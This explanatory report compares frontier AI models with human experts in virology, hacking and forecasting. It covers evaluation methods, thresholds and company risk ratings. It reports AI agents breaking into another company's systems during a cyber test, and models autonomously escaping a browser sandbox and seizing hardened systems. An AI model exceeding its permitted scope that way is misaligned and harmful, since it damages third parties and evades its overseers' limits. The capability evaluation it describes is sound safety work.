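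The median expert put the annual risk of at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Developers would have good reason to apply strong safeguards even if the true increase were a tenth as large.

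The survey presented the virology result as hypothetical, but within months o3 had outscored 94% of individual virologists. This did not necessarily meet the survey's condition, because a top team can pool its members' knowledge and should score higher than most of them would alone. Still, it made the 1.5% estimate relevant much sooner than a hypothetical question might suggest.

However, experts may overestimate how far test scores carry over to practice. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about the Active Site trial. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents forecast that 12% of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. This is a reason to treat the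 fivefold increase in epidemic risk as a rough upper estimate for 2025 models, though one small trial can't show that experts are generally wrong about AI and biology.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from the number of people who could make a pathogen, which is closer to what a laboratory trial measures. It supposes that AI lets another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

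The Active Site trial found a slight decrease in the share of beginners who finished the core tasks, though the top of its confidence interval was an increase of just over 10 percentage points. The tasks were also easier than making influenza, because participants had materials and equipment ready and did not have to connect the stages into one project. The trial therefore doesn't support an increase as large as the one in this scenario, but it can't rule one out.

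### High scores and few ideas

Two leading experts in pandemic science tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could think up new biological threats, and reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the exercise in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. OpenAI invited the experts to use a version of the model without safeguards, in a secure setting. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might do when looking for ideas. The model had trouble combining known concepts into anything new. OpenAI did not publish the details because they could be dangerous.

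A model can score 61% on the VCT and still have few original ideas. Every VCT question has an answer that several virologists have already agreed on, and a model trained on the writing of thousands of scientists is well placed to find it. Coming up with a new idea is different because there is no agreed answer to find. Anthropic's testers found a similar shortage of original ideas in Mythos 5.1, so the weakness is not limited to one company's models.

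The finding is reassuring mainly about new weapons, which are the concern of OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2. It offers very little reassurance about OpenAI's High level or Anthropic's CB-1, because someone who wants to copy a known pathogen doesn't need an original idea. The exercise also imitated an attacker who doesn't know what to ask. A skilled biologist could supply the idea and use the model for troubleshooting, where its scores are high. The exercise had only two testers, and other experts might have got more out of the model.

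### Is know-how the main barrier?

People who interpret the same evidence differently usually disagree about what has stopped attackers so far. One view is that attackers have mainly lacked the know-how. Zhang and colleagues describe specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons, and believe that models may be lowering it. SecureBio points out that its questions cover the problems that virologists expect people to fail at without experienced help. If the public is safe because people fail at these problems, a model that can solve them is dangerous, and its rank among virologists is a useful warning.

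The other view is that technical knowledge is less scarce than materials, hands-on laboratory skill and the desire to kill large numbers of people. A model can't supply that desire, and so far it can supply materials and skill only indirectly. The Active Site trial gave participants the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and more than nine in ten still failed, with or without AI.

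How much the choice between these views matters depends on whether the people who gain knowledge from a model already have everything else they need. In an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to cause an epidemic, and 50 of them have the knowledge and 50 have the practical skill. A model then raises the number with the knowledge to 170, an increase similar to the one Zhang and colleagues found. If knowledge and skill are unrelated, 5% of the people with the knowledge also have the skill, both before and after the increase, so the expected number with both rises from 2.5 to 8.5.

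But people usually acquire knowledge and skill in the same training. Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 people with the knowledge also have the skill, which leaves only 10 skilled people without the knowledge. The model gives the knowledge to 120 of the 950 people who lack it, which would include about one of those 10. The number of people with both rises from 40 to 41. The same improvement in test scores more than triples the threat in the first case but hardly changes it in the second.

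The laboratory trial supports the second view for beginners, but less firmly than its main result suggests. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it by themselves, so practical skill may be less scarce than experts assumed. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models failed there partly because they gave wrong information. Newer models may have narrowed that gap in know-how. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, o3 scored 49.2% and the strongest version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, scored 60.0%.

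Practical skill could also become less important if models can run laboratory equipment themselves. Turner describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so an attacker would still need access to one even if the model scored perfectly.

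A high VCT score probably matters most for people who have laboratory training but lack a particular piece of knowledge. They can describe a failed experiment, judge whether a model's advice makes sense and carry it out. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model could substantially help some of them, such as laboratory experts with little computational experience, although it had important weaknesses in judgement. Neither trial included such people. OpenAI uses the VCT as evidence about novices, but the test consists of questions that trained virologists ask, so it is better evidence of how much a model could help someone who already has some training.

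## What do contests with human hackers say about cyber risk?

In cybersecurity, evaluators can test much of the harmful act itself, for example by letting a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine. In biology, they can't release a virus to see whether a model's advice works. Cybersecurity evaluators still began by comparing models with people, partly because contests already ranked human hackers. During 2026, OpenAI dropped difficulty levels based on human skill and came to rate its models mainly by what they could break into.

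GPT-5's results in attack simulations and in a contest with human hackers differed widely. In August 2025, it failed all five of OpenAI's end-to-end attack simulations when given no hints. Later that year, it beat 93% of the active teams in one of the world's hardest hacking contests.

### Puzzles sorted by skill level

Hackers practise and compete on capture-the-flag puzzles. Each puzzle hides a string of text, the flag, which a player can reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness. Evaluators like these puzzles because a computer can check the flag.

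To test GPT-5, OpenAI collected more than 100 public puzzles and sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Its in-house cybersecurity expert judged how much skill each one required. Puzzles in the top two levels had to require at least two linked steps and more than copying a textbook example. The levels are based on one person's judgment rather than the scores of students or professionals, so they are not human baselines as defined earlier.

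The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts its own puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, with both models dating from spring 2026. A reader can't tell whether GPT-5.5 does better or worse than a typical expert without knowing how often human experts solve the same tasks.

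Difficulty labels can also be a poor guide to which challenges a model will solve. The security company Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber, in which models attack current software and hardware, and groups the challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top level, Elite, so that label did reflect difficulty, but both solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

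The skill a puzzle requires also changes as people get better tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technical users still found the harder puzzles very difficult with eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with an AI agent such as Claude Code. A puzzle that once required a professional may therefore now require only the ability to install the right program.

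By July 2026, OpenAI's models had solved most of its original puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a replacement set of 63 puzzles that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power, so the company was now defining difficulty by what its own models failed at. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, and OpenAI retired the set before testing Astra.

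### Ranking AI in live contests

Unlike those levels, a live contest has real people attempting the same puzzles at the same time. The puzzles are also new, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, organised AI tracks at two contests in March 2025. The best AI team came 20th in the first, where competitors could solve every puzzle on their own computers. Palisade had aimed to make the puzzles hard enough that its own agent would solve about half, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19 out of 20. Tied teams were ranked by speed, so places near the top depended more on how quickly teams finished than on whether they could solve harder problems.

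The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was larger and more varied. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports that 8,129 human teams registered and the best AI agent came 859th, solving 20 of the 62 puzzles. Palisade's own agent, built on Claude Code, fell from 21st in the first contest to 2,496th, in the bottom half of the teams that solved at least one puzzle. Its software was not designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required, so a developer looking only at its rank would have badly underestimated the underlying model.

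Later in 2025, Palisade entered GPT-5 in three contests, using a simple method described in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). The researchers pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and sometimes showed the model an error message so that it could correct its answer. In the hardest contest, GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It outperformed about 90% of teams in the other two.

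GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of the hardest contest before other teams overtook it. It solved only ten puzzles across all three contests, so its high percentiles depend on few successes. The world's third-ranked team finished next to GPT-5, in 24th place. This suggests either that results vary a lot between contests or that strong teams don't always make a full effort, so GPT-5's placing doesn't show that it is the third-best hacker in the world.

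Reworr and colleagues conclude that AI "outperforms 93% of human experts", but the contest ranked teams rather than individuals and was open to non-experts. They also say AI could not yet carry out a full cyber operation by itself. Their finding is best read as evidence that GPT-5, with almost no special preparation, was very good at a particular kind of puzzle.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

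A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated probability. Several groups have applied METR's method for software tasks to hacking. Once they have human times for the tasks, they run the model on all of them and fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A standard form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t / h)^b has to equal one quarter. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so the same model could have a horizon of an hour or a quarter of an hour depending on how reliable it has to be.

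The estimates also depend on how evaluators measure the time people take. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes in June 2025. Palisade had estimated about an hour, using the contest from that March. The two used different tasks and agents, but the way they measured time probably explains part of the gap. Palisade counted the time from when a typical participant first opened a puzzle until they submitted the flag, which can include meals, sleep and work on other puzzles.

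In its later study of GPT-5, Palisade measured solving times from when the organisers published each puzzle. On one puzzle, GPT-5 took 35 minutes, while the median successful team took 5 hours and 52 minutes and the fastest took 25 minutes. It would therefore be misleading to call this a six-hour task for a person.

Studies from early 2026 were more careful and found much longer horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research with ten professional security experts. The study found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could solve tasks that take human experts about three hours half the time, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

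AISI measures time horizons at an 80% success rate. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The change raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

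AISI can't say by how much, because its test was too easy for these models. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, although AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Six successes are also weak evidence about long tasks in general. By the calculation used earlier for small groups of experts, a model that solves six out of six might still be unable to solve up to 39% of similar tasks.

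Human data is also sparsest for these long tasks. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and estimated times for the rest, and it has only a few human times for the six longest. The method works well for measuring how fast models improved up to early 2026, but it can't measure the leading models of late 2026 without much longer tasks, and having people complete those is expensive.

### What these comparisons leave out

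Players in a hacking contest know that each puzzle contains a planted flaw, but someone attacking a real system doesn't know whether it has a usable one, so they have to decide where to look, which signs to pursue and when to give up. A model could be excellent at exploiting planted flaws and still waste weeks on a real system.

Contests also don't punish noisy failures. In the earlier pass@12 example, a 10% chance of success per attempt became 72% over 12 attempts. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the attempts are attacks and each failure carries a 25% chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out. The chance of failing and still being able to try again is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, so the overall chance of success is

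0.1 × (1 + 0.675 + 0.675² + … + 0.675^11) ≈ 0.30.

Detection more than halves the attacker's chances, although the attacker's skill at the attack itself hasn't changed.

The ability to avoid detection has also improved little. In Irregular's tests of smaller, well-defined skills, Astra's average success rate was 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% at evading security controls, compared with 51% for Sol. A contest rank would reflect the gains in the first two skills without showing that evasion barely improved.

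Another difference is how much the attacker knows about the target. Evaluators often give a model the source code, while an outsider attacking a company's private software may have only the finished program. However, the lack of source code is becoming less of an obstacle. In OpenAI's tests on privately developed programs without source code, Astra worked out 99.2% of the programs within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

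RAND points out that tests that measure only offence also omit what defenders gain from the same models. If a model helps companies fix flaws faster than it helps attackers exploit them, its rank among hackers could rise while successful attacks become rarer.

Cyber ranges fill some of these gaps by testing whether a model can plan and complete a whole attack on a simulated network. In AISI's first two ranges, the model started with access to a small network. AISI says its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview completed one of the first two, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other in 3 of 10.

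AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such work, so the results measure the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

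### What moved OpenAI's rating up to Critical

Three of OpenAI's decisions show how its evidence changed.

| Model | Puzzles and contests | Tests closer to a real attack | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Ahead of 93% of active teams in an elite contest later that year | Solved none of five range scenarios without hints | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 96.7% on the harder puzzle set | Found flaws in hardened software but completed no attack | High |
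| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Puzzle set retired | Completed attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Critical |

GPT-5 had 30 attempts at each range scenario and, with hints, occasionally solved two of the easier ones. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved one easy scenario twice without hints, probably because it kept working for longer. In tests by Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, and OpenAI rated GPT-5 below High.

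A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It can do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a February 2026 launch, the first that the company treated as High.

To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was Critical, OpenAI had it attack widely used software with extra security protections. The model worked for days at a time, found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, it searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control. Contest puzzles require much less of that judgement, which helps explain why Sol scored 96.7% on them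 but couldn't complete an attack here.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. The most important evidence came from runs in which Astra received a goal, source code and standard tools, and could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts supervised these runs for safety and validation but were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research.

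Astra completed an attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In both runs, it used flaws it had discovered itself.

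OpenAI relied less on Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

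Irregular's results were less dramatic than OpenAI's. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven Elite ones. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because the two groups tested different targets under different conditions. OpenAI's tests had access to the public internet, while Irregular's did not. In OpenAI's test, the model got through the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, but in one of Irregular's successful browser attacks the sandbox had been turned off.

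The Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has described complete attacks on only two. These are strong evidence that Astra can carry out such attacks, but weak evidence of how often it can succeed. Even a few such attacks could cause great harm, so OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples, and AISI's December result makes the rating more convincing. A rating below Critical did not guarantee safety either. In July, OpenAI agents that did not involve Astra had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test.

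### Would a human percentile have given the same answer?

When a model crossed a percentile threshold would have depended on where OpenAI set it. If OpenAI had set it at the 90th percentile of active teams in an elite contest, GPT-5 would have crossed it in 2025, months before OpenAI rated any model High and at least ten months before Astra reached Critical. At the time, GPT-5 couldn't complete even OpenAI's easier range scenarios without help.

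GPT-5 outperformed about 93% of the 368 active teams and about 97% of all 715 registered teams. If the risk threshold had been the 95th percentile, whether GPT-5 crossed it would again have depended on which teams OpenAI counted.

OpenAI could have acted too late if it had set a stricter threshold and waited for a model to beat the best human hackers at everything. If the best people can solve some of Irregular's Elite challenges, Astra would still have been below that threshold when it broke into a hardened browser. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI agents don't need to be better than people to be useful to attackers, as long as they excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

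Puzzle scores would not have distinguished Astra from Sol either, because Sol had already solved nearly all the puzzles. OpenAI's newer tests could still distinguish them. One consists of 22 challenges involving software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1. In 2025, a percentile would have been a useful reason to start building such tests, but OpenAI could not have used it to predict which model would pass them.

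### Mythos Preview and flaws in real software

Claude Mythos Preview's test scores can be compared with what happened in real software. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and developing an attack that uses it as separate abilities. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about developing attacks, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

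Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good. Epoch AI found two reasons the models had looked similar. Some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests that were close to saturation. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap between the models.

The evidence about finding flaws is more ambiguous. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These counts can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model.

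Reports from individual organisations differ too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

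These reports can both be right because Mozilla compared the model with people, while curl's maintainer compared it with earlier AI tools, which had already searched the same code. The startup AISLE also says small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. That supports the view that older models were already good at finding flaws, although recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program.

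Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, said he was "50/50" on that question. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had gone on general release without causing a catastrophe. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos, and the pace of progress behind it, as a national security risk that required urgent action.

Epoch AI is closer to the alarmed view on developing attacks and to the sceptical view on finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those advantages matter because people have to check each reported flaw before fixing it. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

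## What does it mean when a model forecasts as well as the best people?

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems are about as accurate as teams of top human forecasters at predicting public events a few weeks or months ahead. Forecasting is useful for comparing models with people because evaluators don't need judges or experts who agree on an answer key. They ask for the probability of an event, wait, and score the forecast against what happens. They can measure a model's accuracy without testing any people, and measure human accuracy separately.

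### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while someone who says 90% can expect 0.25. No forecast has a better expected score than 0.21, because the outcome is partly chance. If good forecasters are already close to that limit, a model could outrank all of them while being only slightly more accurate.

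Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well on questions with obvious answers, so a fair comparison requires giving everyone the same questions or adjusting for difficulty.

### A crowd is not a typical person

Evaluators usually compare models with the general public, with superforecasters, or with a crowd's combined forecast, often the median. Beating a crowd's median forecast is different from beating most of the individual forecasters in the crowd.

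Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which happen. Each person gives two events an 80% chance and the third a 20% chance, with a different event getting the 20% each time. Each person's average Brier score is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64) / 3 = 0.24. But the median forecast for every event is 80%, so the crowd's median scores 0.04. A model that gives each event a 70% chance scores 0.09, which is better than every individual's score but worse than the crowd median's.

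Real crowds benefit in the same way. Metaculus, a forecasting website, takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent forecasts more weight. This median has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

AI researchers usually use "superforecaster-level" to describe a model that matches the combined forecasts of several experts. Recent studies define the term this way, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). This is a higher standard than matching a typical superforecaster.

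### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a forecasting test that releases new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are often about one-off events. The others are based on databases and ask, for example, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In 2024, 500 members of the public answered 20 questions each in a one-hour survey. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days and could discuss their forecasts in the second half. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best model 0.122, where lower is better.

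In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

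The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to compare people and models that answered different questions. On market questions, it adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the Brier score of the market price, which is a combined forecast by traders. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters had beaten the market by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and that Cassi's system had beaten it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). With intervals this wide, the difference of 0.0047 could easily be chance. The human figure comes from only 57 questions.

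A forecaster's published score can also change when the forecasts haven't. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, based on the same forecasts from 2024. Dominus found that newer, harder questions had shifted the whole scale.

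Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects to comparing improving AI systems with old human forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", which is hard to reconcile with the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues describe. The objection to the baseline's age is stronger, and the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

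### Leaked answers and market prices

A model can appear to predict an event it learned about in training. Older tests tried to avoid this by asking about past events from after the model's training data ended. Karger and colleagues warn that the stated end date may be wrong and that later training can add newer facts. Even a few leaked answers matter when scores are close. If a model would otherwise score 0.100 but knows the answers to 5% of the questions, it scores 0.095. That improvement is about as large as the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

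ForecastBench prevents such leaks by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. But evaluators have to wait: a new system takes 50 days to reach the main leaderboard, and some database questions are about dates ten years away.

Even when leaks are avoided, a model's forecasts can still depend on human ones. On market questions, ForecastBench gives models the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus found that the superforecasters had these prices too and that some mentioned them in their reasoning. The models and superforecasters therefore had similar help, but their scores partly reflect the knowledge of the traders who set the price.

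Seeing the market price helps simpler AI systems a lot. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. An uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The median score for the benchmark's own baseline models was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected more information than the price they were given. Dominus also tested Cassi's system and the superforecasters separately, since others had already singled them out, and both beat the market. Copying the market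 price can't alone explain that result, because a copied price is no more accurate than the original.

### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus tests people and AI systems on the same new questions, which avoids ForecastBench's problem with old human forecasts. In spring 2026, it compared a team of its ten best bots with ten Pros, forecasters it selects for their track records and clear reasoning. The Pros had three days for each question and could confer, while the bots had 90 minutes. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, but they could search the web, where they may have found market prices for similar events.

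The score for each question is 100 × ln(b / p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast when Pros said 70% |
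|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6, from the p-value | 69.8% |

The latest result, published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives no good evidence that either the team of bots or the team of Pros was better (p = 0.935). A larger team of bots would have done worse. The median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, because combining forecasts helps much less when many of the forecasters are poor.

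The individual rankings changed far more than the team scores. In spring, the best bot outranked one of the ten Pros, and in summer it outranked six, a rise from the 10th to the 60th percentile of Pros. The bot team's score improved by only one point. Ranks can change this easily because the Pros' scores are so close together. In the spring results from Metaculus, their average scores ranged from 18.6 to 25.3, each with a margin of error of roughly six to eight points.

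Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against individual people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, which was still in progress. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier had thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

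### Does forecasting skill count as a risk?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no risk threshold for forecasting skill, so matching superforecasters does not by itself require stronger safeguards.

The EU's code comes closer, because its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that could cause systemic risk. Companies that sign the code consider such capabilities when they identify risks, but forecasting isn't one of the four risks the code specifies for all of them.

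One reason to worry is that forecasting is part of planning. A group trying to seize power, or an AI system pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, would have to predict how others would respond to each possible move. That requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still need to test. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that models were especially poor at estimating the probabilities of combinations of events. Those models are long out of date, but matching the best forecasters on single events doesn't show that newer models can compare plans well.

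Better forecasts could also give their owner an advantage in financial markets, but only if they are more accurate than the market price. For example, a contract might cost 60p and pay £1 if an event happens. If the event has a 63% chance, a buyer gains 3p on average before fees. If the chance is 60%, the buyer gains nothing on average, even if every other forecaster is less accurate.

The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. Cassi's results suggest that an AI system can improve on market prices. But according to Good Judgment, a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions found that an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market data. People can sometimes beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the prediction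 market Polymarket. The superforecasters would have led whoever won Alaska, which was still undecided. Sixteen races on the same day are a small sample, since a national swing affects many of them at once.

The argument that forecasting would help attackers is mostly theoretical. In the earlier hacking example, an attacker with 12 attempts had a 30% chance of success when each failure carried a 25% risk of discovery. If better forecasts helped the attacker choose targets where that risk was 10%, the chance of success would rise to 48%. Tournament results are weak evidence that a model could provide such forecasts, because tournament questions cover public events with plenty of news coverage, while information about a company's ability to detect an attack is usually private.

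One argument that forecasting is mainly beneficial is that many public decisions depend on it. Karger and colleagues note that early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic prompted lockdowns, and that human forecasts are often slow and expensive. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that even experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, so asking a specialist isn't always a good substitute. The experts who overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory are one example.

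Accurate forecasts could also make AI development safer. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal to require developers to estimate when their models may exceed the highest risk tier reached so far by any of them. Good estimates would give developers time to prepare safeguards.

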